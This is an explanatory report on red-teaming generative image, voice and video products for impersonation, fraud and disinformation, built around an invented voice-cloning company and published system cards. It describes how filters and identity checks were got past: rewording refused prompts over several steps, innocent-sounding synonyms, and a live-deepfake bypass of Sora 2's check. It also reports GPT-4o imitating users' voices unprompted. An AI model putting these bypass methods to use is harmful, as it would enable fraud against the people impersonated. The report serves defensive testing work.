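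The computing environment can also distort the result. The Japan AI Safety Institute warns that an attack on a live system may slow it down for customers and set off many alarms, so it suggests asking for some alarms to be suppressed during the test. This is sensible, but the test then can't show whether those alarms would have caught a real scammer. The institute's guide also asks testers to report whether the system's operators noticed a successful attack, so it would be better to leave at least some alarms on.

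### Testing and recording

Testers' instructions depend on how much the developer already knows about the risks. When OpenAI is looking for new risks, it often lets testers explore freely. When it wants to check a known problem, it may specify the subject, the threat model and the format of the results. The instructions can also describe the product, its safeguards and its known weaknesses.

Each tester documents findings, usually in a set format. The record commonly includes the exact request and output, the category of harm, a severity rating, and the reasons for that rating. The reasons are especially useful when the output looks harmless to someone without the tester's background. When an attack succeeds, the Japan AI Safety Institute also recommends including screenshots and any other evidence of the success.

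Testers need more than one striking output to establish a problem, because a generative model can respond differently to the same request. When Microsoft's team tested an image generator for gender stereotypes, it sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the images by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues contrast such problems with traditional security vulnerabilities, which testers can usually reproduce and explain.

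The invented company's team uses the version with full safeguards. It writes 60 requests in the volunteers' voices and runs each one five times. Thirty of the requests ask for money, and the text filter blocks these in 138 of 150 runs. In the other 30, a frightened relative only says there has been an accident and begs the listener to stay on the line. The filter blocks these in 9 of 150 runs. The testers get past the consent box every time by ticking it.

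The record for the worst case contains the text, the audio, the volunteer's name and the number of successful runs. The investigator enters "high" under severity and adds a note explaining about the lawyer. Without that note, a reviewer could mistake the sentence for a line from a radio play.

### Deciding what counts as a violation

After testing, staff have to decide which findings an existing policy covers and whether they break it. If no policy applies, Ahmad and colleagues say, the developer must decide whether to write one or change how the model behaves. They acknowledge that outside testers and the developer may disagree about what is acceptable. The developer decides, so it may release something a tester considers dangerous.

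The invented company has a rule against cloning people without their consent and another against fraud. Uploading a stranger's voice clearly breaks the first. The frightened relative's speech is harder to classify because it breaks no rule about text, and novelists, film-makers and charities that teach people about scams have reasons to generate it.

The hacker wants the company to ban emergency pleas anyway. A ban would stop some scams but also block many legitimate requests, and scammers could switch to blander words. *MUTE* (2026), a study of a method for protecting voice recordings, lists a request to repay an old debt to a new bank account as an example of financial fraud, though friends often send each other messages like that.

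So the company keeps its text rules unchanged and treats the consent box as what failed. Testing alone couldn't have settled this, because it is a choice about whom to inconvenience. Another company might reasonably have accepted more false blocks.

### Repair and retest

Testers usually don't fix the problems they find. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and product teams have the resources to develop fixes. Under the Japanese guide, the product's manager draws up an improvement plan, ranks the problems by urgency and risk, and combines quick measures with more fundamental ones. If testers find a critical problem, they report it immediately instead of waiting for the final report.

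OpenAI's *Red Teaming AI Systems* (2024), a summary of a talk by Ahmad, describes three common kinds of repair. The developer can change the model, add a safeguard around it (such as a list of blocked words), or change its policy. Each has side effects. Microsoft runs several rounds of attack and repair, which it calls break-fix cycles, partly because a repair can introduce new risks.

*MimicLM* recommends speaker verification and consent checks before anyone clones a voice, and the fictional company adopts both. The speaker must now read a randomly chosen sentence into a microphone, and software compares the speaker's voice with the uploaded recording.

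The Japanese guide advises testers to repeat the original attacks from their records after a repair. The team repeats all 300 runs, and every attack fails because the speaker isn't there to read the sentence. The result is encouraging, but the company designed the repair to stop exactly those attacks. A real scammer would adapt, so the hacker attacks the new check with synthetic speech from another tool and gets through in 11 of 40 attempts. After the company adds a detector for artificial voices, she gets through in 2 of 40.

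The company also has to test the fix on honest customers. Of 200 who try it, the check wrongly rejects 12, several of whom have a cold or a poor microphone. One customer wants to recreate her voice from old recordings because she lost it to illness, so she can't read the sentence aloud. The company sets up a manual review for people like her, and the testers must then check whether a scammer could deceive the reviewers.

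The investigator also checks free tools and finds one that makes an equally good clone with no consent check, so the repair will do little to stop a determined scammer. It could still stop scammers who would give up without an easy commercial product, but the test can't measure how many of them there are.

### Turning findings into evaluations

A red-team campaign is expensive, and the product will change after it ends, so developers turn the findings into automated evaluations that they can rerun on each new version. According to OpenAI, the original findings aren't enough by themselves because expert red teaming covers many risks but produces only a few examples of each, too few to measure any one risk properly.

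A language model writes variations on the testers' requests. Experts label a selection with the correct response to each request, creating what OpenAI calls a golden set. A program then runs the cases and grades the results.

OpenAI's testing of DALL-E 3 is a clear published example of red-teaming for disinformation. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes the image generator as a component of ChatGPT, so a language model handled each user's request before it reached DALL-E 3. According to Ahmad and colleagues, open-ended testing revealed gaps involving sexual content, self-harm and images prone to spreading misinformation. OpenAI chose some narrower topics within these areas and used GPT-4 to generate more prompts from those the testers had written. It also used GPT-4 as a classifier to check whether the language model refused each forbidden request or rewrote it sufficiently before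 passing it on.

This evaluation is fast and repeatable, and it targets the point where OpenAI could intervene. But the classifier analyzed only the text sent to the image generator, so OpenAI needed other checks to catch misleading pictures produced from acceptable descriptions.

The Decoder's *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3* describes red-team testing of the image generator. Testers found that certain requests for a particular visual style could get realistic, potentially deceptive images past the defences. OpenAI later ran 500 synthetic prompts against a combination of blocked words, rewritten prompts and an output classifier, and the number of images showing public figures fell to zero. The result is impressive, but it covers only public figures, who are relatively easy to count. The test would have missed other misinformation, such as a convincing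 picture of an explosion with nobody famous in it.

For *MUTE*, speech researchers wrote 13 texts that simulate misuse of a cloned voice, including three about financial fraud and two that impersonate an authority. They paired the texts with recordings to make 250 cases and used the same cases for every speech model, so a difference in the results should reflect the models and not the choice of text.

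The invented company expands its 60 requests to 1,000 in a dozen languages. The investigator labels 300, and the company adds 200 legitimate requests from authors and film-makers so that the evaluation measures false blocks as well as the block rate. It then runs the set before every update, because an update that makes the voices more expressive might also make the synthetic-speech detector less reliable.

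### Other developers' procedures

Ahmad and colleagues give much more detail about choosing people and access than about repairs. Their list of key steps puts data and evaluations directly after testing, although they mention elsewhere that OpenAI made repairs. The Japan AI Safety Institute's guide has 15 steps, and the last five cover analysis, reports, an improvement plan and follow-up. The guide is about systems built around language models, but these five steps apply equally well to a voice product. A developer could use OpenAI's method to find problems and the Japanese guide to make sure somebody fixes them.

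The Japanese guide advises analysing the system from an attacker's point of view while it is still being planned, and OpenAI says it brings testers in as early as is reasonable. The interviews in *Organization Matters* suggest that many companies start later, often after development and just before release, when it is difficult to use the findings to change the design. If the invented company had waited that long, it might have had time to lengthen its list of blocked words but not to add a new consent check.

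OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, published its own manual, the *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), in October 2026. It has eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. The sequence closely resembles that of a penetration test. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, explains in its account of the draft that during reconnaissance, testers infer how a system works from the way it refuses requests. After the test, they add successful attacks to the checks that run automatically whenever the software changes, much as OpenAI does with its evaluations.

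Some of these phases fit misuse testing better than others. The persistence phase tests whether a compromise can outlast a single session, for example by corrupting an AI agent's memory. That matters when the attacker is an intruder, but the grandmother's scammer has his own account and doesn't need to compromise anything. NeuralTrust describes impact mainly as exposed data and how far the damage spreads, so a team testing a voice cloner would have to add the losses of people who never used the product.

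*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* broadens this criticism, arguing that current practice focuses too much on how models behave and too little on how they work within applications and affect the outside world. Microsoft's approach partly addresses this by starting with a harm and testing whole systems. Even so, the open questions that Bullwinkel and colleagues listed in January 2025 included which new risks to look for in video generators.

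### Automated red teaming

Microsoft's red team built PyRIT, an open-source toolkit, when it had too many products to test entirely by hand. PyRIT generates variations of a prompt, carries out known attack strategies and scores the outputs, including images and other media. The team can also run an attack many times to estimate how often it works.

OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) reports that early automated methods tended either to repeat known attacks or to invent new ones that failed. To solve this, OpenAI had one model brainstorm goals for an attacker, then trained another to achieve them. The second model was rewarded for succeeding, with an additional reward for attacks that differed from its previous attempts.

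In *TEAR*, He, Hou and colleagues (2025) extend automated testing to video, imagining a developer who audits its own video generator before release. Their system looks for descriptions that seem harmless to a text filter but produce a forbidden video, because the harm comes from the order of events. A trained language model writes the description, the generator makes the video, and automated judges assess both. Another model uses the video and the judges' comments to revise the description, and the cycle repeats.

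Starting from 390 harmful ideas, the system succeeded in 82.3% of cases on one open-source generator and 80.5% on another. The best existing method the researchers tried succeeded in about 57%. Descriptions developed for one generator also worked on others 76.4% of the time on average, which suggests the generators share a weakness.

*AUTEUR* (2026) applies a similar idea to programs that generate sound effects and scenes from text. A language model plans each clip in parts, such as the main sound, the setting and the qualities of any voice. A second model listens to the clip and suggests revisions, and a third helps make the final judgement. The success rate was 79.4% on the open-source model TangoFlux and 95.6% on the commercial service Kling.

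The system could revise each test case repeatedly, so these figures don't mean that nearly every prompt worked on Kling. It needed an average of 2.4 attempts there, compared with 7.6 on TangoFlux. The automated judges also made mistakes. Human reviewers listened to the clips from the two open-source models, and their majority verdict on whether a clip was harmful matched the automated one 88.9% of the time. They confirmed 86% of the supposed successes. Counting only the confirmed cases lowers the combined success rate on those two models from about 76% to 65%.

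Neither *TEAR* nor *AUTEUR* has a separate category for impersonation, fraud or disinformation. *TEAR* covers violence, gore, self-harm, pornography, illegal activity and disturbing content, and *AUTEUR* has similar categories. This is probably because a judge can recognise a stabbing from the clip alone, but can't tell whether a speaker agreed to have their voice cloned, or whether a sentence is meant for a radio play or a scam call. Software could automate part of the test by measuring how closely a cloned voice matches the original, but a perfect match isn't evidence of misuse, because honest customers want one too.

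Of the 15 red teamers interviewed for *Organization Matters* in 2025, 11 had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the ones available. According to the Japanese guide, automatic scans report many attacks as successful when they aren't, so experts should check the results by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that AI judges worked well for simple tasks, such as recognising hate speech, but were less reliable in specialised fields like medicine.

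Automated tools have the clearest advantage over human testers in repetitive work. They can write thousands of variations, run them overnight, sort out the obvious cases and repeat the tests after an update. The invented company uses a program to try its scam scripts in 30 more languages and discovers that the text filter hardly works in four of them. The human testers would have missed this because nobody on the team speaks those languages.

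More capable models are likely to take over some of the creative work too. OpenAI already uses models to brainstorm attackers' goals, and the Japanese guide notes that AI agents sometimes find routes that experts hadn't considered. A model could probably have drafted the company's threat model, and perhaps suggested the crying grandson and the lawyer if it had been trained on enough fraud reports. The decision about emergency pleas would be harder to hand over, because someone at the company has to answer to the novelist whose audiobook is blocked and to the family that loses its savings.

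## What published tests of image, voice and video products found

OpenAI publishes the results of its own testing in system cards, and Google does so in shorter documents called model cards. The older cards describe several flaws that testers found before the public could. OpenAI's 2026 cards have more careful statistics, but most of them include less about who did the testing and what they found.

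### DALL-E 2

Testers got sexual images past DALL-E's defences by using visual synonyms, or innocent-sounding terms, which exposed a weakness in any filter that reads only the prompt. Ahmad and colleagues don't report how many of these terms the testers found, or how often OpenAI's strengthened defences stopped them. They do say that outside testers were useful for inpainting, a new form of interaction that lets a DALL-E user replace part of an existing picture.

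OpenAI also learned from early use of DALL·E 2. It gave access to a limited group of trusted users in April 2022, and by 18 May they had made more than 3 million images, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022). OpenAI used this experience to improve its text filters, and planned to admit up to 1,000 more people a week. A slow release is a useful extra test, although trusted users do not represent scammers well.

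### GPT-4o's voice

GPT-4o can listen to speech and answer aloud. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that more than 100 outside testers worked on the model in four phases from early March to late June 2024. The testers came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them.

| Phase | Testers | Version | Type of conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early model, still in development | Single exchanges in speech and text |
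| 2 | 30 | Early safeguards | Single and longer exchanges, with images as input |
| 3 | 65 | Improved safeguards | Longer exchanges, with images as input and output |
| 4 | 65 | Final candidates, in the iPhone app | Live conversation, with video as input |

During testing, the model occasionally answered in an imitation of the user's voice, unprompted. OpenAI describes these cases as rare, but they were a problem because it didn't want users to be able to clone voices with the product. The model could evidently pick up a voice from an ordinary conversation and reproduce it, whether or not the product offered that as a feature. Testers using a threat model built around a scammer would probably have missed this, since the user wasn't trying to do anything wrong.

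OpenAI trained the model to speak only in preset voices that the company had created with actors. It also built a classifier that checks the voice while the model is speaking and cuts off the audio if it doesn't match the chosen preset.

In OpenAI's tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation from the preset voice (a recall of 1.0). About one alarm in 25 was false in English and one in 20 in other languages (a precision of 0.96 and 0.95). The test clips included other preset voices, human voices, and recordings in which the model had copied a voice from the prompt. OpenAI doesn't give the number of clips. The classifier limits the effects of unintentional voice imitation, but OpenAI acknowledges that the model can still do it.

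OpenAI listed other weaknesses it had not yet fixed. Poor sound, background noise, echoes and interruptions while the model spoke all seemed to weaken the safeguards. Testers could also get the model to repeat false information and produce conspiracy theories, and they worried that an emotional voice would make these more persuasive.

OpenAI's automated tests were badly suited to measuring the problem with noise that human testers had noticed. OpenAI had a text-to-speech system read its existing written safety tests to the model, then graded transcripts of the answers. The model avoided unsafe answers 93% of the time in speech and 95% of the time in writing. But the synthetic voice speaks clearly, with nobody talking in the background, and OpenAI warns that results in real use may differ for this reason.

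OpenAI tested persuasion in an experiment on people, and none of the later cards discussed here reports a similar experiment. It surveyed more than 3,800 participants in US states without a close Senate race. Audio clips in the model's voice shifted political opinions 78% as much as clips recorded by a person, and conversations with the model had 65% of the effect of conversations with a person. A week later, OpenAI measured effects of 0.8% for the AI conversations and −0.72% for the AI clips.

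The experiment has a human baseline, so it provides a rough estimate of uplift, which was zero per listener. A propagandist might still gain from being able to run thousands of conversations at once cheaply. The result doesn't transfer easily to fraud, since preferring a political party is very different from deciding to send bail money to a supposed grandson.

### The first Sora

In early 2024, testers worked with a Sora model that lacked the safeguards of a finished product. From September to December, testers in nine countries tried successive versions of the product and examined more than 15,000 outputs. OpenAI thanks 20 of the testers and the company Scale AI by name, and notes that taking part doesn't mean they endorse the release.

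Some of the most revealing attacks took several steps. Over many attempts, testers learned which words triggered a refusal and rephrased their requests. They then chose the most worrying clip that got through and built further videos from it. This led to forbidden material that no single prompt could have produced. OpenAI doesn't report how often this worked, but a filter that judges each request separately is clearly less effective against someone who works in small steps.

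Testers also uploaded public images and AI-generated media and altered them with Sora's editing tools. They found gaps in the filters on both uploads and finished videos. A user could upload something harmless and edit it into forbidden sexual or violent content, or into a deepfake. Stricter checks on uploads wouldn't solve this, because the upload itself may be harmless.

OpenAI adjusted its prompt filters, lists of blocked words and classifier thresholds in response to the testing. It also restricted the riskiest feature, uploading pictures or videos of people, even though artists had told OpenAI that they valued it. At launch, only a subset of users could use the feature, under close monitoring, and they couldn't upload pictures or videos that showed minors.

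The artists also gave OpenAI evidence about legitimate use. More than 300 early users had made over 500,000 requests, compared with the red team's 15,000 generations. From this, OpenAI concluded that a tool for film-makers should allow more freedom on some sensitive subjects than ChatGPT does. This makes testing harder, because a request that would be suspicious in a general chatbot may be normal in a film studio.

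OpenAI tested its safeguards against nudity and suggestive content on roughly 200 violating samples. The input checks stopped 97.25% of them, and the input and output checks together stopped 97.59%, a difference of about one video.

OpenAI reports that its filter for deceptive election content had a recall of 98.23% and a precision of 88.80% on about 500 synthetic prompts. The filter missed fewer than two in 100 of the forbidden requests, and about one in nine of the requests it flagged was legitimate. The prompts may have been easier to classify than real ones. OpenAI used GPT-4 to write synthetic prompts for its evaluations, and the filter, itself a language model, might detect deceptive requests written by another model more reliably than those written by a dishonest campaign worker.

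OpenAI also designed its election safeguards narrowly, to stop deceptive content that shows fraudulent, unethical or illegal activity. The clip Tobac imagined, of long queues at a polling station, shows no such activity, so even a filter that caught every prohibited example in OpenAI's test would probably let it through.

OpenAI published much fuller results for its classifier that detects children, giving the number of mistakes in each of four groups of images, nearly 5,000 in total. The classifier recognised 1,555 of 1,589 images of realistic children, and wrongly flagged 323 of 1,050 images of fictional ones, such as cartoons. The results are fuller partly because child safety is such a high priority, but also because this classifier is easier to grade, since a reviewer can usually tell from a picture whether it shows a child, but not whether somebody will post it as news.

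### Sora 2

In September 2025, OpenAI reported results for Sora 2 based on thousands of adversarial prompts from its red teaming. It ran the prompts through a "helpful-only" version of the video model, made to comply with requests instead of refusing them, then checked whether the finished product's safeguards would stop the resulting videos. This test is demanding in one respect, because it checks the safeguards without the added protection of the model's own refusals.

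| Type of content | Block rate | False blocks, as a share of harmless videos |
|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity or sexual content, without a real person's likeness | 96.04% | 3.80% |
| Adult nudity or sexual content, with a likeness | 98.40% | 2.40% |
| Self-harm | 99.70% | 5.40% |
| Violence and gore | 95.10% | 3.00% |
| Forbidden political persuasion | 95.52% | 1.33% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.82% | 0.89% |

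The table has no row for scams or for impersonation in general, although OpenAI's rules for Sora prohibited both. The row on sexual content that uses a person's likeness covers one kind of impersonation, but not a video that impersonates a company director to announce a fake investment. OpenAI mentions classifiers against videos "that could be used for certain fraudulent purposes" but doesn't give their block rate. It also gives no block rate for its attempt to keep out all real people who hadn't opted in, although its red teaming covered the use of likenesses.

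It is also unclear how independent the testing was. In the card's overview, OpenAI credits internal red teamers with identifying new challenges, but in the section on red teaming it describes work by external testers from its network. Both groups may well have taken part, but OpenAI doesn't give the number of testers, their countries or the dates of their work, all of which it had published for GPT-4o's voice.

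At launch, OpenAI restricted uploads of photos that showed realistic people. By March 2026, it let users make videos from photos of family and friends if they attested that those people had consented, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). This resembles the invented company's consent box, which its testers got past by ticking it. But OpenAI also applied stricter limits to these videos than to others and always added a watermark when users shared them. *Creating with Sora safely* mentions red teaming to explore new risks but gives no results. The earlier block rates predate this change, so they don't measure how well the new rules worked.

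### OpenAI's 2026 image generators

When OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o in March 2025, vetted outsiders from its own network and from Scale AI tested the feature. According to OpenAI (2025), they began after an internal round of testing and were free to develop their own ways around the safeguards. OpenAI then converted thousands of their conversations into automated tests.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) gives detailed results from automated tests but doesn't mention outside red teamers. OpenAI used 3,112 prompts designed to produce forbidden images. An automated grader judged each image ten times and, by consensus, found that 685 broke the rules. OpenAI's safeguards caught 658 of these, or 96.1%. OpenAI also reports that 99.1% of the attempts ended safely, but this includes the 2,427 images that the grader considered harmless.

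The model also has a thinking mode, in which it can reason and search the web before it makes an image. In this mode, the safeguards caught 406 of 464 forbidden images, or 87.5%, a much lower rate than in the standard mode. But the thinking mode produced far fewer forbidden images to begin with, because OpenAI had trained it to turn harmful requests into safe ones. As a result, about 0.8% of all attempts ended with an undetected forbidden image, compared with 0.9% in the standard mode.

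OpenAI gives no breakdown by type of harm for Images 2.0, so we can't tell from these figures whether the safeguards are better at stopping gore or fake bank documents. It did test uplift for biological weapons, by trying to get the model to make images, such as infographics, that would help a novice produce dangerous substances. A bioweapons expert checked the images and, in limited cases, found them accurate enough to potentially help. OpenAI therefore applied the safeguards it would use for a model with high biological capability. A bank's fraud investigator could assess forged invoices in much the same way.

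OpenAI breaks down its results for ChatGPT Images 2.5, from September 2026, by category. Overall, 1.09% of adversarial prompts led to an undetected forbidden image on one version of the model and 1.41% on the other, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. None of these differences was statistically significant. The worst category was "nonviolent and violent wrongdoing", at 2.86% and 3.27%. This category might include fraud, but OpenAI doesn't specify.

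In both cards, OpenAI warns that without safeguards, greater realism could allow more convincing deepfakes. But in the results for Images 2.5, it counts fabricated or compromising depictions of real people under "Other", a category that also includes religious satire and attempted jailbreaks. The rate for the whole category was 1.64% on one version and 1.53% on the other, but the rate for deepfakes alone could be much higher or lower.

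On the main version of Images 2.5, about 90% of the political prompts produced an image that the automated grader rated safe, compared with about 10% of the sexual prompts. The model may have turned most of the political requests into something harmless, but the grader couldn't account for false captions that someone might add later.

OpenAI warns that the automated labels may contain errors and that the results apply to a fixed set of tests. It doesn't mention outside red teamers for Images 2.5 either. They may still have taken part, or the tests may include cases that outsiders wrote for earlier products. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists a card for a newer version, Images 2.6.

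### GPT-Live

OpenAI's 2026 voice models can listen and speak at the same time, which makes them better at natural conversation and potentially at deceptive phone calls. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes three rounds of testing by internal and external red teamers in several languages. The testers started before the models had any safety training and worked without the filters used in the finished product. They tested for risks including impersonation, scams and manipulation.

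This is a promising design for finding out what the models can do, but OpenAI reports little of what the testers found. After the early results, it prioritized sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm. It describes voice cloning and impersonation as "policy-compliant by default", which presumably means the models didn't imitate people even before OpenAI added safeguards. If so, that is a clear improvement on GPT-4o. But OpenAI doesn't report how many times the testers tried or give a separate result for scams.

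The figures closest to fraud are for "illicit behavior". On difficult examples from real users, the larger GPT-Live model responded acceptably 97% of the time, compared with 74% for its predecessor. OpenAI built the test from cases that older models weren't yet handling ideally, so the predecessor was bound to do badly. 97% is still a good result on hard cases, but readers can't tell how many of those cases involved fraud.

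### Google's model cards

Google says less than OpenAI about individual findings. According to Google DeepMind's *Veo 2 Model Card*, specialist internal teams and recruited participants tested the video generator, and Google had independent outside experts evaluate it separately. The *Veo 3 Model Card* describes a mix of internal and external red teams.

Gemini Omni Flash can create and edit video from text, pictures, sound and other videos. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Omni Flash* (May 2026), reports red teaming by specialists "who sit outside of the model development team". They could be Google employees from another department or people from outside the company. Google also used automated red teaming. It doesn't give the number of testers, describe anything they found or publish any safety results.

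Google's most informative disclosure is that at launch it restricted Omni Flash's ability to change what people say in an existing video, while it worked out how to offer the feature safely. The restriction protects people better than a filter that catches 96% of attempts, at least until Google releases the feature. But readers can't tell whether testers had found a particular problem or Google was just being cautious.

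Omni users who want an avatar of themselves must first record themselves saying a series of numbers, a Google product director explained in eWeek's *Google's Gemini Omni Wants to 'Create Anything' From AI Video Prompts*. The invented company's hacker sometimes got past a similar check with synthetic speech, so it would be useful to know how often attacks on Google's check succeed, but Google doesn't report this in the May card.

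Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) gives scores for image quality, with margins of error, based on people's comparisons of the model's pictures with those of Google's earlier models and three competitors. It gives no equivalent scores for safety. It lists six kinds of content that Google's policies aim to prevent, including hate speech, harassment and bad medical advice, but not impersonation, fraud or disinformation. The list may be incomplete, since Google's separate rules for users prohibit misinformation and misrepresentation. For more on safety, it refers readers to the model card for Gemini 3 Flash, the underlying language model.

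Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026) covers software that translates speech aloud as people talk. Google again describes its testing in general terms, publishes no safety results and does not discuss impersonation. It lists as known limitations that the translated voice may change after a long pause and that the software may get stuck on one voice when several people are speaking quickly. OpenAI treated an unexpected voice from GPT-4o as a safety problem and measured how well it could detect it. Google's problem may be less serious, because nothing in its description suggests that the software imitates users without being asked, but a listener could still attribute a sentence to the wrong person.

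Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) similarly lists child safety, dangerous content, sexual content and medical information as key areas for the company's content policies. Google often updates its products and their model cards, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists newer cards for Omni 1.2 Flash, Nano Banana 2.1 and Gemini 3.8 Audio.

### What the developers disclose

The table compares what OpenAI and Google published about eight of these products.

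| Product | Red teamers | Size of the test | Closest figure for impersonation, fraud or disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o voice, 2024 | More than 100 outsiders | Four phases over about four months | Wrong voice detected: recall 1.0 |
| Sora, 2024 | Outsiders in nine countries | More than 15,000 generations | Deceptive election content: recall 98.23% |
| Sora 2, 2025 | Internal and external, no number | Thousands of prompts | Sexual content with a likeness: 98.40% blocked |
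| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, 2026 | Specialist teams, no number | Not given | None |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0, 2026 | Not mentioned | 3,112 prompts | None |
| Gemini Omni Flash, 2026 | Specialist teams, no number | Not given | None |
| GPT-Live, 2026 | Internal and external, no number | Three rounds | None specific to these harms |
| ChatGPT Images 2.5, 2026 | Not mentioned | Not given | "Other", including depictions of real people: 1.64% undetected |

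These are only two companies. Services that sell voice cloning, such as ElevenLabs, carry a greater risk of impersonation because their purpose is to copy a particular person's voice.

The older system cards are good evidence that testing before release finds real flaws. OpenAI had little reason to invent a report that its model started talking in a user's voice, and the fix it describes suits the problem. The Sora testers found gaps that a list of forbidden prompts would probably have missed, because the attacks depended on combining several tools. In each case, though, the evidence that the fix worked comes from the company that made it. OpenAI had two independent evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, assess GPT-4o, but they examined whether the model could act autonomously or scheme, not whether people could use its voice for fraud.

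The cards are much weaker evidence about how many flaws remain. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that a developer might disclose which versions it tested, the subjects covered, the testers' backgrounds, and selected examples that influenced its decisions. Selecting examples this way favours problems that the company fixed. If a tester reported a convincing scam call and the company accepted the risk, the finding might not have influenced any decision and could easily be left out of the card. OpenAI did list unresolved weaknesses in GPT-4o, but publishing such findings is voluntary.

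A card may give no figure for scams because the company didn't test for them, tested and found little, or found something it preferred not to publish. GPT-Live's testers did cover scams, which rules out the first explanation. All three remain possible for Gemini Omni Flash.

Developers have a good reason to withhold prompts and recordings, since a precise account of a successful attack could help the next attacker. The same reason doesn't justify withholding how many scam calls the testers attempted and how many the model complied with, because those two numbers would be of very little use to a scammer.

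## Tests by outsiders after release

Outsiders can check a developer's claims about its safeguards by signing up for the finished product and trying to make something harmful with it. They have to test it with all its safeguards on.

When outsiders find a fault, testing before release may have missed it, or the developer may have known about it and released the product anyway. The product may also be working as intended, under rules that allow what the outsiders consider harmful. More red teaming would help only with faults that testers missed, and few of the faults that outsiders reported in 2025 and 2026 clearly belong in that group. More of them look like risks that a developer accepted, and in several cases nobody outside the company can tell which explanation applies.

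### False news from Sora 2

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources and sells data on false claims, tested Sora 2 two weeks after its release. Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025), in *OpenAI’s Sora*, report that two analysts took the 20 newest claims from the company's database, which had all spread between 24 September and 10 October 2025. They left out six about named officials because OpenAI had said that Sora wouldn't depict public figures. They typed each claim as a plain statement and tried up to two other wordings if Sora rejected it.

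Sora made videos of 11 of the 20 false claims at the first attempt. It initially blocked the other nine, but made videos of five of them after one or two rewordings, for a total of 16. Most of the videos looked like news bulletins, with an anchor reading out the claim. Sora made videos of all five claims that came from Russian influence operations, including three about fraud in Moldova's election.

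The four refusals concerned a painkiller and autism, vaccines and cancer, the National Guard pepper-spraying protesters, and an attack on a British synagogue. NewsGuard couldn't work out why Sora blocked these and not the others.

The result doesn't contradict OpenAI's own block rates of over 95%, because OpenAI published no rate for false news. NewsGuard didn't measure how often legitimate requests were blocked. A filter that rejected every invented news bulletin would have scored perfectly on this test, but it would also have blocked satirical ones. NewsGuard also didn't report showing the videos to an audience. It noticed mismatched lip movements and abrupt cuts, but thought an unsuspecting viewer might still believe the videos.

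OpenAI's spokesperson, Niko Felix, replied that its policies prohibit misleading people through impersonation, scams or fraud, and that it takes action when it detects misuse. This suggests that a made-up bulletin becomes a violation when someone presents it as real. OpenAI had named "misleading generations" as a risk when it released Sora 2. The most likely explanation for most of the 16 videos is that OpenAI accepted this risk and relied on labels and later enforcement.

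The election videos are harder to explain. OpenAI designed the first Sora's election filter to stop deceptive content showing illegal activity, and a video of a Moldovan official destroying ballots seems to fit that description. OpenAI may have changed the rule, tuned the filter mainly to American elections, or failed to notice the gap. Its published results for Sora 2 don't show which.

Testers do seem to have missed one fault. Sora blocked requests that named Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, but on 10 October NewsGuard described him indirectly and got videos of a man who resembled him. The same request failed on several accounts on 15 and 16 October, as did similar attempts to depict Donald Trump and Elon Musk. OpenAI's policy clearly covered this case, and the company seems to have fixed the fault quickly. The problem should have been familiar, since testers had used innocent-sounding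 terms to get past DALL-E's filters years earlier.

Sora also generated a video of a supposed Coca-Cola spokesperson announcing that the company would end its sponsorship of the Super Bowl, which Coca-Cola doesn't sponsor. A check for real people's faces can't stop this because the spokesperson doesn't exist, but the video arguably broke OpenAI's written rule against impersonation.

### Sora 2's identity check

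Sora's opt-in rule for depicting real people worked only if OpenAI could verify who was opting in. To set up a cameo, a user had to turn their head and say numbers on camera, and confirm that they weren't impersonating anyone. An impostor who passed these checks could make videos with the victim's face and let other users do the same.

Reality Defender, which sells software for detecting deepfakes, got past Sora 2's identity check within 24 hours of the launch. Colman, who runs the company, explains in *How We Bypassed Sora 2's Identity Safeguards in Under 24 Hours* that its researchers collected public footage of chief executives and entertainers and used it to imitate their faces and voices live. He says every attempt succeeded, but doesn't say how many attempts they made or how many people they impersonated.

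*OpenAI's Sora Underscores the Growing Threat of Deepfakes* (Ostrovsky, 2025) includes OpenAI's answer. A spokesperson said the researchers had "built a sophisticated deepfake system" and that OpenAI was continually strengthening Sora against such misuse. Colman told the same reporter that "any smart 10th grader" could figure out the tools. If OpenAI is right that the system was sophisticated, the check may still have stopped most would-be impostors. Giving the task to some amateurs would have tested this, but neither side reports doing so.

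Reality Defender had a commercial reason to publish. Colman ends his article by inviting readers to try his product, which he says flagged every one of the fakes with over 95% confidence. But he doesn't mention testing it on genuine videos, and a detector that flagged every video as fake would have caught them all too. He also argues that companies building generative tools can't police their own output. One check on one product is limited evidence for such a broad claim, and the claim favors a company that sells outside detection. However, OpenAI didn't dispute in its reply that the attack had worked.

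OpenAI's rules plainly prohibited impersonating someone this way, so the company either missed the flaw or accepted it. OpenAI published no result for the identity check. Its testers may never have tried a live deepfake, or may have tried one and judged that few users would bother. OpenAI has since shut down Sora, so outsiders can't repeat the attack to see whether the promised improvements worked. The same kind of attack is worth trying on the similar check in Google's Gemini Omni.

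### Consent to clone a voice

In March 2025 the non-profit Consumer Reports published an assessment of six voice-cloning products. According to IT Brew (2025), the testers tried to clone an employee's voice from existing audio. Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) reports that the main criterion was whether a product had any technical way to ensure that the speaker had consented or to limit customers to their own voices. The table combines IT Brew's account with details and prices from NBC Miami.

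| Product | Consent check | Result | Price of a clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | A box to tick | No barrier | $5 |
| Lovo | A box to tick | No barrier | Free |
| PlayHT | A box to tick | No barrier | Free |
| Speechify | A box to tick | No barrier | Free |
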